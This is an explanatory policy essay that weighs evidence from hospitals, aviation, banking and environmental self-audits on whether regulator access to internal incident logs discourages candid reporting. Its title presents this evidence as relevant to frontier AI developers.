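# Does regulator access to incident logs discourage candid reporting? The evidence from hospitals, aviation and banking, and what it implies for frontier AI developers

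## What incident logs are, who reads them, and how a loss of candour would show

An incident log is an organisation's internal record of events that caused harm, broke a rule or could have caused harm. Hospitals, airlines, banks and frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) all keep such logs. Many entries come from employees, who may be describing their own mistake or a colleague's.

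Regulators want to read these logs because smaller failures often come before an accident. But many practitioners warn that staff will stop writing things down once an official can read them. This is usually called chilling, meaning that staff report a smaller share of events, or report them less frankly, because they fear who will read the reports. If the practitioners are right, a regulator who demands the whole log makes it less useful to both the regulator and the organisation, which needs it to find its own faults. Otherwise, a regulator who accepts only occasional notices of serious events misses most of what the organisation knows, for no benefit.

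### One report, from the employee to the regulator

Industries define incidents and near misses differently. The glossary of WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) defines an incident as "any deviation from usual medical care" that injures a patient or poses a risk of harm, and a near miss as an incident that did not reach the patient. Outside medicine, a near miss is usually any event that could have caused harm but did not. A patient who swallows the wrong pill and is unharmed has had a near miss in this general sense, but not in WHO's. The general sense is more useful for comparing industries. European aviation law uses the term "occurrence" for any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if nobody corrects it.

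That law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), sets out in unusual detail how a report is made and handled. If an engineer signs an aircraft back into service and realises the next morning that she left an engine cover unlatched, she has 72 hours to report it through the airline's own system. The airline must appoint people to handle such reports independently and protect her identity, sharing her name with other staff only when an investigation requires it. These people classify the risk, store the report in a database and look for the hazard behind it.

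The airline then has 72 hours from learning of the event to send the details to the national aviation authority, or to the European agency if that agency certified the airline. If the airline's analysis finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days of the engineer's report and, in principle, final results within three months. The authority keeps the report in a national database that holds no names, and copies it to a European repository within another 30 days. The public sees an annual review with aggregated, anonymised figures. States may also publish individual reports after removing anything that identifies a person or a company.

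Every airline must also run a voluntary reporting channel, for hazards that the compulsory list misses. It need only forward the voluntary reports that may involve an actual or potential risk, unless a member state requires it to forward all of them. Funahashi's *Comparative Analysis of Aviation Safety Information Feedback Systems* (2010) found that the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Japan differed more in their voluntary reporting systems than in their compulsory ones.

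### Telling the firm and telling the regulator

An engineer decides whether to report an incident to the airline, and the airline decides whether to report it to the regulator. Different people make these decisions for different reasons, though people often conflate them when arguing about whether regulator access discourages candour. An engineer may fear for her job or her licence, or may just be embarrassed. An airline worries about fines, lawsuits and its reputation. A regulator can therefore receive very little either because a firm hides what its staff candidly tell it, or because staff keep quiet and the firm has little to forward.

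American hospitals offer evidence on both decisions. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice sampled patients harmed by hospital care and asked what the hospitals did about each case. Its *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported*, published in July 2012, examined events that states require hospitals to report to them. An estimated 12% of harm events nationally met a state's reporting requirements, but hospitals reported only 1% of all harm events to states. Most of the reportable events that hospitals left out had never entered their own reporting systems, so the hospitals had nothing to forward.

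HHS OIG's later report, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), examined only events that hospitals had already recorded internally, 94 in all. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these externally, but they reported only five. Hospitals had to report eight of the 15 to a state, but reported only one. Two of the events that they failed to report to states had contributed to a patient's death. The inspector general suspected confusion more than concealment. One hospital, for example, did not report a bowel infection because its staff thought the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewing physicians found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Hospitals also reported seven of the 79 events that no rule required them to report. The sample is too small to support a general theory, but it shows that information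 can be lost between a firm and its regulator as well as between an employee and the firm.

### Four kinds of exposure

"Exposure" is a loose word, and four quite different things go under it.

Regulator access is a supervisor's right to read the internal log. An embedded inspector, a government supervisor stationed at the organisation with continuing access to its staff and records, has the fullest form of this right. Mandatory notification is a much narrower arrangement, in which the organisation must by law report defined events to the regulator, but the regulator doesn't read the rest of the log. Public disclosure releases reports, or figures that name the organisation, outside the organisation and the regulator, in practice to journalists, litigants and competitors. Individuals can be punished without any outside reader, since a manager can dismiss a nurse because of her own report.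 A prosecutor can also bring criminal charges, as happened to RaDonda Vaught, a Tennessee nurse convicted over a fatal medication error.

An employee who doesn't mind the regulator reading her report may still worry that the regulator will pass it to a prosecutor. Lawmakers try to prevent that with use limits, which are rules on what a regulator may do with a report. Under the European Union regulation, authorities and airlines may not use occurrence reports to attribute blame or liability, and states must refrain from proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they learned of only through a report. The regulation also adopts the principle of just culture, a policy of not punishing honest mistakes while still punishing gross negligence and deliberate violations. But national criminal law takes precedence over the ban on proceedings, so employees are least protected against criminal prosecution,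 which they have most reason to fear.

American law instead protects what hospitals tell patient safety organisations, outside bodies that a 2005 statute created to collect and analyse hospitals' reports. This protection is so strong that even HHS OIG excluded those reports when it counted how often hospitals told outsiders about harm.

A drop in reporting after a prosecution is evidence that prosecutions discourage reporting, but it counts against regulator access only to the extent that staff expect logs given to a regulator to end up in court.

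### Why a count of reports cannot settle the question

Most organisations know how many reports they received. Few know how many events took place. The two are connected by a simple identity:

reports = events × capture rate

The capture rate is the number of events reported divided by the number that occurred. If 1,000 events occur and staff report 14% of them, the log holds 140 reports. If it holds 280 a year later, either twice as many events occurred, or staff were more candid and reported twice the share of them, or both changed. An unchanged count is just as ambiguous, because events could have risen while the share reported fell.

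| Events | Capture rate | Reports | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14% | 140 | Starting point |
| 2,000 | 14% | 280 | Twice the events |
| 1,000 | 28% | 280 | Twice the candour |
| 2,000 | 7% | 140 | Twice the events, half the candour |
| 500 | 28% | 140 | Half the events, twice the candour |

For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), HHS OIG interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals. Ten said their data were sometimes hard to interpret, for instance because a rise in one type of report could mean more events or better reporting.

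A regulator who sees only notices from the firm is worse placed still, because the firm's decision adds another factor:

notices = events × capture rate × share that the firm forwards

Reading the log directly removes the last factor, the share of reportable events that the firm forwards. If the five reports out of 15 are a rough guide, the firm forwards a third of what it should. A regulator with access to the log would then learn of more events than before even if the capture rate fell by almost two thirds. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of access, because the hospital learns only from what its staff record and gains nothing to offset a fall in the capture rate.

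The identity also leaves out frankness. If a nurse files the form but omits why the error happened, the number of reports is the same. Researchers have to read the reports to notice the omission.

### How researchers separate candour from safety

One method is to use a comparison group. Suppose ten hospitals open their logs to an inspector and ten similar hospitals do not. Reports fall by 20% in the inspected hospitals and by 5% in the others. The 5% presumably reflects something that affected all the hospitals, such as a quieter winter or a new computer system, which leaves a drop of about 15 percentage points to explain. This is much better than a simple before-and-after count, but it still does not isolate candour, because the inspector may have made the hospitals safer, leaving fewer events to report.

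To rule that out, researchers need a count of events that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. In hospitals they can use chart review, in which clinicians check patients' medical records for signs of harm. In air traffic control, software can detect that two aircraft came too close, whether or not the controller reports it. Administrative records are another source. Minnesota's health department said in Hospital Peer Review's *'Mandatory or not,' errors are going unreported* (2008) that it checked death records every month for events that hospitals should have reported, and that it required the licensing boards for doctors and nurses to pass on any they had heard of. The official in charge called the death records "only a partial cross check", since many reportable events are not fatal. Chart review can also miss events, because a frightened nurse may keep a mistake out of the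 patient's record as well as the incident log.

Researchers can also look at which reports disappear. Staff who fear a new reader will keep quiet when it is safe to do so, so reports of minor events and events that nobody else would notice should go first, while reports of events that a colleague, a patient's family or a machine would reveal should continue. Suppose a log holds 100 reports of private slips and 40 of conspicuous failures. If, after an inspector arrives, reports of private slips fall to 50 and reports of conspicuous failures stay at 40, that suggests staff are withholding reports out of fear. If they fall to 70 and 28, both by 30%, it is more likely that the workplace has become safer or that staff have tired of the form.

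Serious events can be inconspicuous. In the 2012 review by HHS OIG, hospital staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only 2 of the 18 events that ended in permanent disability or death. A fall happens at a particular moment, usually with a witness or a bruise, and hospitals train staff to report it, whereas a fatal infection builds up over days and looks like bad luck. Severe events may therefore be a bad yardstick for researchers who assume that reporting of them is stable because nobody could hide them.

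Organisations can fail to report even conspicuous events. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* (2025), a running list of the inspector general's studies, includes a finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that put Medicare residents in hospital with a major injury. The pattern of missing reports is therefore best used to compare a log before and after a change in who reads it, because gaps at a single point in time are weak evidence that people are afraid to report.

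### How much harm hospital logs miss

The best-known measurement of a capture rate is the 2012 review by HHS OIG, which concluded that hospital staff did not report 86% of the events that harmed patients. Investigators took a random sample of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Nearly one million of these patients left acute-care hospitals in October 2008, and the final sample included 780 of them.

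The chart review had two stages. First, nurses searched the records for signs of possible harm, and investigators flagged patients whose billing codes showed a condition that had developed in hospital and patients who were readmitted within 30 days. This produced 420 cases. Physicians then read those records in full and identified 302 events. Of these, 128 were serious, and most of the serious events had prolonged the stay, caused permanent harm, required life-saving treatment or killed the patient. The other 174 needed treatment but did no lasting damage. An event could count even if nobody had made an error.

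The investigators then wrote to the 195 hospitals concerned, described each event, and asked whether an incident reporting system had captured it and, if so, for the paperwork. Hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40, or 14%. All 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system meant to record harm of all kinds.

The investigators asked hospital administrators why events had gone unreported. Administrators said that staff had not seen 62% of all events as reportable, because there was no obvious error or because the harm was a known side effect, slight or common. Staff had reported only one of 17 events involving catheters. A further 25% of all events were of a type that staff normally reported, and administrators suspected that staff had lacked time or assumed somebody else would report them. None of the hospitals whose administrators gave interviews kept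 a list of events that staff had to report.

The administrators who gave those explanations did not mention fear. That is some evidence against fear as the main cause, but not strong evidence, because they were writing to a federal investigator and were not the nurses who had kept quiet. WHO lists fear of retribution among the reasons few health systems capture harm well. Fear of inspectors in particular is unlikely to explain most of the 86%, because hardly anyone from outside was reading the logs. The private accreditation bodies that inspected most American hospitals told HHS OIG that they looked at what hospitals did with safety information, and examined the reporting system itself only if something else pointed to a problem.

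The true capture rate may be higher than 14%. The request came two years after the events, and some hospitals may have lost records or withheld them for fear of liability.

The 86% figure is also old. Its latest successor, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, appeared in July 2025 and examined 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals provided responses for 266 of the events. They had missed 49% of these and demonstrably captured 94, or about 35%. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* explained that the inspector general could not tell either way for the other 16%, which is unsurprising in a survey sent out five years after the events. The true capture rate therefore lies somewhere between 35% and 51%. Serious events were again no more likely to be recorded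 than temporary harm, and staff again often had not thought of the event as harm.

The improvement does not show that staff became more candid, because the 2025 review counted an event as captured if it appeared in an incident reporting system or any other surveillance system the hospital ran. According to Fierce Healthcare, a review of medical records had flagged 54% of the captured events and a real-time patient monitoring system 40%. Nurses and doctors may be no more forthcoming than they were in 2008, and hospitals may just have become better at finding harm that nobody reports.

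## The view that outside access makes people stop reporting

People whose own work depends on reports often warn that outside access discourages staff from reporting. In 2005, Peter Slavin, then president of Massachusetts General Hospital, said that mandatory reporting promotes accountability but can make some providers more reluctant to report errors, according to California Healthline's *Most Hospitals Do Not Support Mandated Medical Error Reporting Systems*.

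Safety chiefs at Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic control across Europe, were convinced that the central system they had set up for incident reports was not working. According to FlightGlobal's *Eurocontrol bemoans reluctance of staff to report lapses*, many countries had failed to protect reports and reporters from the law, so "no-one dare use them". In a joint press release on Swiss court cases, IFATCA, which represents air traffic controllers worldwide, and ECA, which represents European pilots, wrote that such cases "create a climate of fear" and make people reluctant to submit reports. IFATCA was still pressing for just culture in 2025, when it presented *Supporting Air Traffic Controllers' Incident Reporting and Investigation* to the heads of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

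Bank supervisors use a similar argument to defend their own secrecy. *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (Berlin, 2015) quotes a vice chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, who told Congress in 1999 that banks need to know supervisors will keep their information "in the strictest confidence". American Banker's *A Case Against Disclosing Camels Ratings* compares a bank examination to a candid chat with a colleague and asks readers how they would talk if the whole company were going to get the transcript.

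Air traffic controllers fear prosecutors, hospitals fear litigants and bankers fear investors. These fears don't on their own show that people would report less if a regulator read the log and told nobody.

### The reporter's inequality

That argument starts from the choice facing an employee who has made or seen a mistake. She reports it if

expected benefit > chance of sanction × cost of sanction

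The benefit of reporting may be a fixed hazard, a clear conscience or a manager's thanks. The sanction may be a reprimand, dismissal, a lawsuit or the loss of a licence.

Many nurses gain little from reporting an error. *Patient Safety and Quality* (2008), a handbook from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, notes that error reports are difficult to complete and that staff seldom hear what changed as a result. Fear of discipline and malpractice suits also gives nurses a strong reason not to report, and a detailed report creates evidence of an event that the nurse could otherwise have concealed.

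Suppose a nurse values the benefit of reporting a slip at $1,500. She thinks there is a 2% chance that her manager will punish her for it, which would cost her $50,000. The expected cost is $1,000, so she reports. Then an inspector starts reading the log, and she sees an additional 1% chance that reporting will lead to the loss of her licence, which she values at $200,000. This raises the expected cost to $3,000, so she doesn't report.

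Even if the inspector has no wish to punish anybody, the nurse acts on her own estimate of the risk. She can't be sure that his successor will be as lenient, that he has no duty to refer certain cases, or that a court will never order him to hand over his copy. An additional reader lowers her risk only by restraining someone who already reads the log, for example by stopping a manager from retaliating.

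The effect should be strongest for near misses. The handbook cites an estimate that these can be 300 times as frequent as events that harm patients, but staff often think them too unimportant to report. Because the benefit of reporting one seems so small, even a slight increase in risk can deter them. The same reasoning applies to each detail they include in a report. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, argues that providers who are forced to report may leave out the details.

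The inequality gives the direction of the change but not its size. An employee whose benefit from reporting far exceeds the harm she expects from it will keep reporting no matter who reads the log. Other employees never weigh the two because they don't see the event as reportable, as was the case for many of the hospital staff in HHS OIG's reviews.

### Prescott's model of bank examination

Edward S. Prescott, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, made a similar argument about banks in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008). His model covers what a bank tells its regulator, but not what employees tell the bank.

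American supervisors examine most banks every year and rate them from one (best) to five (worst) on capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The rating is called CAMELS, after the initials of these six areas. Investors would like to see it, and since supervisors have already paid to produce it, publishing it appears to add no cost.

Prescott and Slivinski (2009), in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*, argue that publishing a supervisor's findings makes banks less forthcoming when they are in trouble, which is when the supervisor most needs to know. A supervisor cannot see everything in a bank and relies partly on what the bank provides. A weak bank that tells the truth has to deal with the supervisor's response, and if the findings are published, it also suffers the market's reaction. A strong bank has nothing to fear from either.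 If findings are published, the supervisor must therefore either accept worse information or spend more to uncover what banks withhold.

Prescott argues that if banks could choose whether to publish their own ratings, nearly all would end up doing so. Imagine five banks, rated from one (best) to five (worst). If none publishes, investors treat each as an average bank, a three. The banks rated one and two then publish to show that they are better. The remaining three now average four, so the bank rated three publishes as well. That leaves an average of four and a half, so the bank rated four publishes. Only the bank rated five stays silent, and investors can infer its rating. Each bank knows beforehand that its rating will come out, so it has the same reason to withhold information from the examiner as it would if publication were compulsory. Supervisors who want candour must therefore stop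 banks from releasing their ratings, as American law does.

The unravelling depends on banks being unable to fake a rating. That condition doesn't hold for incident logs, because a hospital can lower its count by discouraging reports. If hospitals competed to publish low counts, the pressure on staff could be worse than anything in Prescott's model.

Prescott and Slivinski objected to publishing routine bank examinations, but they made an exception for the 2009 stress tests of the 19 largest American banks, which were meant to reassure investors. They assumed that a supervisor would read the bank's records. The model still gives some support to the fear that regulator access discourages reporting, because "dealing with the supervisor" is a cost to the bank even when nothing leaks.

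### Would higher penalties restore candour?

The financial economists Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt replied to Prescott in a 2024 CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings*. They pointed out that banks in his model have reason to mislead supervisors even under confidentiality, so supervisors already need penalties for lying. They also objected that he leaves out the benefits of publication, above all the pressure that informed investors put on a badly run bank. Where those benefits exist, they argued, the solution is to publish and raise the penalties for untruthful or incomplete answers.

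In terms of the reporter's inequality, a penalty for silence adds something to the left-hand side:

expected benefit + (chance that silence is discovered × penalty for silence) > chance of sanction × cost of sanction

In theory, a large enough penalty for lying can offset any increase in the cost of honesty, but the size needed depends on how likely lies are to be caught. Suppose honesty costs a weak bank $10 million in closer supervision, and publication would add $30 million in higher funding costs. If examiners catch half of all lies, publication raises the penalty needed to deter lying from $20 million to $80 million, which is steep but feasible. If they catch one lie in 50, the penalty needed rises from $500 million to $2 billion, and a bank near failure may be unable to pay either amount.

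Some concealment is nearly impossible to prove. The American Banker article distinguishes "hard" information, such as the dollar value of loans, from "soft" information, such as managers' own assessment of the bank. An examiner can check a loan balance but can hardly show that a manager was more worried than he admitted. Penalties will therefore be better at getting managers to report accurate figures than at getting them to share their concerns, but much of the value of an incident log lies in frank accounts of why something went wrong.

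Berlin's model tests the reply more formally. A bank knows whether it is strong or weak, and a weak one should raise costly capital. The regulator's own checks reveal the truth with probability *m*. Investors can see when the regulator makes a bank raise capital, even if it keeps its findings secret. A weak bank will then confess only if confession sometimes earns it leniency, and the leniency must be at least as likely as getting away with a lie. If the regulator never asks banks it believes to be strong for capital, this means

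chance of leniency ≥ 1 − *m*

If the checks catch 80% of lies, the regulator must be lenient with at least a fifth of the weak banks that confess, or half if the checks catch only half of lies. A regulator that publishes everything gets no confessions, so it has to check every bank. When a check finds nothing, it demands extra capital whether the bank is strong or weak.

Berlin concludes that secrecy is better when the regulator's checks are accurate, and that publication is more likely to be better when they are poor, because the regulator would then have to be too lenient to get candid reports. So secrecy isn't always better, even in a model that assumes publication stops bankers from being candid.

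In his model, the harsher penalties that Mehran and Spatt propose would strengthen the case for confidentiality. The worst punishment he allows is making a lying bank hold the capital it should have held anyway. If regulators could punish much more harshly, he notes, confidentiality would always be the better policy, because they could get the truth with almost no difficulty.

They can fairly answer that Berlin, like Prescott, counts no benefit from market discipline. But they acknowledge that there is little research on the costs and benefits of releasing examination findings, and that publishing supervisors' assessments of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, would probably not have helped because the assessments were inadequate. Higher penalties could offset some of the chilling effect where examiners can verify the answers, but the reply doesn't work as it stands for soft information.

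### What hospital executives expected

These models assume that exposure reduces candour and work out the consequences. For evidence, people who hold this view often cite *Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems* (Weissman, Annas and colleagues, 2005), a survey published in the medical journal JAMA. The researchers questioned chief executives and chief operating officers at randomly chosen hospitals in six states in 2002 and 2003, and 203 of the 320 hospitals responded. Massachusetts and Colorado required hospitals to report errors and made some of the information public. Pennsylvania and Florida required reports but kept them confidential, and Georgia and Texas had no mandatory system.

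| What executives thought a mandatory, non-confidential system would do | Share |
|---|---|
| Discourage staff from reporting to the hospital's own system | 69% |
| Encourage lawsuits | 79% |
| Have no effect on patient safety, or harm it | 73% |

More than 80% wanted the names of both the hospital and the staff involved kept confidential.

The researchers also described hypothetical errors of varying type and severity and asked the executives what their hospital would do. More than 90% said it would report a serious injury to the state. Far fewer said it would report a moderate or minor injury, even one they would tell the patient or family about.

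That looks like the pattern fear would produce, with minor events going unreported first. But state rules generally cover only serious events, and 23% of respondents said their state's criteria were unclear, according to AuntMinnie's *Do hospital bosses live in terror of error reporting?*. The answers also concern what a hospital would forward to the state, so they don't show whether a nurse would file the report.

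The 69% figure is hospital executives' prediction of how their staff would behave. Executives know their hospitals well, and if they expect staff to report less, they may run the reporting system accordingly. They also have their own reasons to oppose publicity, since the hospital is the one that gets sued. *Mandatory error reporting worries hospital leaders* (2005) reproduces a passage in which Weissman and colleagues acknowledged these "institutional biases."

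In the two states that already released information, 22% of executives were willing to see the hospital named, compared with 4% to 6% elsewhere. Weissman said in HealthDay's *Many Hospital Execs Oppose Mandatory Error Reporting* (2005) that "familiarity with these laws breeds acceptance". Such laws may also pass more easily where hospitals object less, and a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations. Weissman also thought the fear of lawsuits might be groundless. He said that after the University of Michigan's health system and the Veterans Administration became more open about errors, staff discussed more cases while lawsuits and payouts fell.

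Stated intentions are a poor guide to conduct in any case. Contemporary OB/GYN reported on a separate survey of 338 doctors at three teaching hospitals, in which 92% said they would report an error that caused major harm, but only 3.8% had ever done so. For minor harm the figures were 73% and 17.8%. Many of the doctors may never have made such an error, which would explain part of the gap. Relias Media's *Almost 50% of docs don't know how to report errors* adds that about 4% admitted to a major error they had not disclosed, and 17% to a minor one they had not reported. If few doctors had reported one error and withheld another, then about half of those who admitted an error of each kind had reported one, well below the 92% and 73% who said they would.

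The survey of executives is also narrower than the claim it often supports. The 69% figure is for a mandatory, non-confidential system, and the published results include no figure for a regulator who reads the log in confidence. A comparison of executives who were all already reporting to a regulator suggests that publicity itself matters. Those in states with confidential systems said they were more likely to report certain incidents than those in states with public ones, according to *Mandatory error reporting systems concern hospitals*.

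## The view that records stay incomplete until an outsider checks them

People who hold this view argue that there is little candid reporting for regulator access to discourage, because organisations record so little when left alone. When almost nobody outside read hospital logs, staff still left out most harm events, mostly for reasons that had nothing to do with outsiders.

On this view, records become fuller when an outsider has a legal right to ask for them. A hospital that has to explain missing reports to a state board has a reason to list reportable events, train its nurses to use the list and chase late forms. Outside access also makes it riskier not to report. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) reviews economists' models of firms that find their own violations of environmental law. As with banks that withhold information from examiners, a firm's choice depends on the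 consequences of reporting, the chance of being caught if it doesn't, and the consequences of being caught.

Suppose a factory finds an illegal leak. Reporting it would cost $20,000, and being caught hiding it would cost $400,000. If the chance of detection is 3%, silence has an expected cost of $12,000, so the factory says nothing. If more frequent inspections raise the chance to 6%, the expected cost of silence rises to $24,000, so the factory reports the leak.

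Most of the evidence for this view is about managers making that calculation. The same inspector might make a factory's managers more forthcoming but its engineers less so.

### Massachusetts hospitals after the compliance letter

The most detailed hospital evidence is *Holding Hospitals Accountable for Improved Patient Safety* (2008), a study of what 94 acute care hospitals in Massachusetts reported to the state. Since 1986, these hospitals had been required to report serious incidents to two agencies. Reports to the Department of Public Health were open to the public, at least in principle. The study covers only the reports to the other agency, a division of the Board of Registration in Medicine, which licenses the state's doctors. Those reports were confidential, and litigants could not obtain them.

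In August 2003 the division told hospitals in writing that they were failing to comply with the reporting law. The researchers read every major incident report from fiscal years 2003 to 2005, noting whether the patient had died or nearly died and whether the hospital had proposed corrective action. They put the total at 1,317 reports, although their yearly figures add up to 1,319. The non-fatal figures below are the total minus the fatal reports.

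| Fiscal year | Reports | Fatal or life-threatening | Non-fatal | Fatal reports with a corrective action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 (baseline) | 223 | 134 | 89 | 34% |
| 2004 | 544 | 299 | 245 | 38% |
| 2005 | 552 | 260 | 292 | 47% |

Reports rose by 144% in a year and stayed at that level. More hospitals reported, and the average number of reports per hospital rose. The study counts the letter as part of the baseline year, so the baseline figure of 223 may already include some of the letter's effect. If so, the true rise was larger.

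Reports of non-fatal incidents more than tripled over the period, while reports of fatal ones roughly doubled. We would not expect this pattern if people were afraid to report to the board, because non-fatal incidents are usually less conspicuous and so easier to leave out. Severity is only a rough guide to how conspicuous an incident is, however.

The contents of the reports improved more slowly. The share of reports on fatal events that included a corrective action barely changed in the first year, and only the second rise, from 38% to 47%, was statistically significant. For non-fatal events, the share stayed at a little over half. The researchers thought that hospitals learned what the board wanted by reading its written responses, which took more than a year to arrive.

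The study had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without the letter. The researchers also acknowledged that they could not tell from their data whether reporting had improved or incidents had actually increased. A real increase seems unlikely to explain much of the change, since nothing suggests that Massachusetts hospitals became more than twice as dangerous in a year.

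Which part of the board's campaign worked is less clear. Board members visited hospitals, and the division promised better feedback and more collaboration. Feedback is a poor explanation for the jump in the first year because responses were slow. That leaves the letter and the visits, and the study can't separate their effects.

Even after the campaign, only about two-thirds of eligible hospitals were reporting, and that share appeared to have levelled off. The silent hospitals may have had nothing to report, but in that case one would expect them to be mostly small, and the researchers found no link between a hospital's size and whether it reported. They suggested four other explanations:

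- Reporting takes a lot of staff time.
- Hospitals learned little from the board's late or thin responses.
- Failing to report had no real consequences.
- The doctors on hospitals' quality committees did not support the system.

Doctors had distrusted the reporting system from the start because the body collecting the reports could also take away their licences, which makes the rise in reports more impressive. But the researchers called confidentiality the "lynchpin of trust", and the study doesn't show what hospitals would have done if the reports had been public. It therefore doesn't contradict the hospital executives who told Weissman and colleagues that a non-confidential system would discourage staff from reporting.

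It also does not show that nurses became more candid, because the board counted only what hospitals forwarded. A reminder from the state could have raised that number without staff recording anything new.

Fuller reports may also do little to improve patient safety. *Coercive Conformity* (Koricke and Scheid, 2020) compared surgical safety scores at 670 American teaching hospitals in states with and without mandatory reporting. Hospitals in states with a mandate scored slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

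### The near misses that the aviation regulator left out

Regulators keep incomplete records too. In 1981 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lost three-quarters of its air traffic controllers when the government dismissed them for striking. In the following years the agency often cited a falling number of near-midair collisions as a sign that flying was at least as safe as before the strike. The figures came from pilots and flight crew, who could report any encounter they believed was a near miss, however far apart the aircraft were.

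According to *Aviation Safety* (Moore, 1987), a report for the US Congress, a campaign group called the Aviation Consumer Action Project doubted the national figures for near misses and used the Freedom of Information Act to get the raw reports from FAA field offices. The group sampled three of the agency's nine regions and found a significant number of near misses that had never entered the national database.

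Until 1985 the FAA added a report to the database only after an inspector had investigated it. The agency's own inquiry found that inspectors had not investigated some reports and others had never reached headquarters in Washington. From January 1985 the FAA required field offices to forward every preliminary report as soon as possible, logged each one on arrival and gave inspectors 90 days to investigate. It also corrected its earlier figures.

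| Year | Original count | Revised count | Share originally missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 286 | 475 | 40% |
| 1984 | 299 | 589 | 49% |

The original figures showed a 5% rise in reported near misses between the two years, but the revised figures show a 24% rise. More reports did not necessarily mean more danger, since pilots' judgements were subjective and air traffic was growing.

Pilots had filed the missing reports, but the agency had lost them or left them unprocessed, so the gap did not come from a lack of candour. The case is good evidence that an organisation's count can stay wrong until an outsider compares it with the raw records, particularly when the count suits the organisation. Whether people report more when an outsider reads their reports is a separate question, on which the case is weak evidence.

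Pilots don't seem to have reported less after the group published its findings. They filed 758 reports in 1985, up from the revised 589 the year before. The FAA insisted that figures from before and after the change weren't comparable, partly because it had put new emphasis on reporting, so the increase can't be attributed to outside scrutiny. But a strong chilling effect would have been easy to see in the figures.

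### Do firms avoid looking for problems that a regulator might find?

An organisation that fears an outside reader can also protect itself by never looking for problems. This matters most where only the organisation can look. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) gives the example of Occidental Petroleum, which had to send technicians to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at its Texas plants. No inspector could do that, so the regulator depends on firms to audit themselves, checking systematically whether they are obeying the law. But firms may believe that finding a problem makes a regulator more likely to find it too.

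In the 1990s more than 20 American states passed laws to remove firms' fear that their own audits would be used against them. Some of these laws made audits legally privileged, which typically kept regulators and the public from seeing the results and barred their use in court. Others gave firms immunity from penalties for violations they found in an audit and disclosed. If fear of regulators reading audits discouraged firms from auditing, these laws should have led firms to audit more.

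The National Conference of State Legislatures, which provides research to state lawmakers, tested this in a survey of 988 manufacturing plants, reported in Stoner and Miller's *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws* (1999). States with an audit policy had adopted audit guidelines without passing a law.

| State's approach | Plants auditing four years earlier | Plants auditing at the time of the survey | Auditing plants that had ever disclosed a violation found in an audit |
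|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege or immunity law | 74% | 78% | 28% |
| Audit policy only | 76% | 82% | 29% |
| Neither | 73% | 80% | 29% |

Auditing grew slightly more where plants had no protection, though none of the differences between the groups of states was statistically significant. Ninety percent of plants said a very important reason for auditing was to find and correct violations before inspectors did. The prospect of inspection therefore seems to have led firms to check themselves more closely.

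Stoner and Miller were officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had long opposed these laws. The EPA paid for the survey but did not design or conduct it. Only 41% of the plants approached took part, and those that never audited may have been less willing to answer. Among non-auditing plants that did respond, fear that a regulator would obtain the audit and use it against them was the second most important reason for not auditing, after having few compliance problems.

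Plants in unprotected states were also less exposed than the comparison suggests. The EPA had a policy of not routinely requesting audit reports and, according to Stoner and Miller, had seldom used them in enforcement. The survey is therefore good evidence that firms will keep auditing when a regulator could read the results but rarely does. It is weaker evidence that they would keep auditing if an inspector routinely read everything.

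Firms also told the regulator little of what they found. More than 70% of the plants that audited had never disclosed a violation found in an audit. Inspections gave plants a reason to find and fix problems, which is valuable, but they could do so without telling anyone.

### Whether inspected firms disclose more of their own violations

Since 1995 the EPA has used its Audit Policy to encourage firms to disclose these violations. A firm that discovers a violation through its own checks, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the penalty, though it must still pay back any money it saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes violations that cause serious harm, repeat violations, and anything disclosed after the agency has announced an inspection of the facility.

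In 1996 the agency wrote to 22 small steel mills in the Midwest, offering these terms and warning that it would inspect such mills the following year. Twelve mills disclosed violations. The agency also ran a workshop and supplied auditing materials, so this campaign, like the one in Massachusetts, combined a threat with help. Neither campaign had a comparison group.

Larger studies have compared firms that received different amounts of attention from regulators. *Coerced Confessions* (Toffel and Short, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement measures such as an inspection or a prosecution. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) summed up the research as showing that companies are most likely to disclose violations "when they fear they will get caught".

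Stafford's study has the widest coverage, with about 631,000 facilities regulated for hazardous waste, of which 325 disclosed a violation in 2001. She estimated the chances of disclosure and of a later inspection together, because each may affect the other, and accounted for each facility's type, record and state laws.

Facilities were more likely to disclose if inspectors had visited them in more of the previous five years. At least one inspection in that period roughly doubled an otherwise typical facility's chance of disclosing, from about 0.02% to 0.04%. An inspection in 2001 itself made no significant difference. The same pattern held among the roughly 35,000 facilities that produced the most waste.

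The effect is large in relative terms, but very few facilities disclosed violations. Inspectors also tend to visit facilities they suspect, so part of the link could exist because inspected facilities have more violations to disclose. Stafford warned that her analysis did not model how violations arise.

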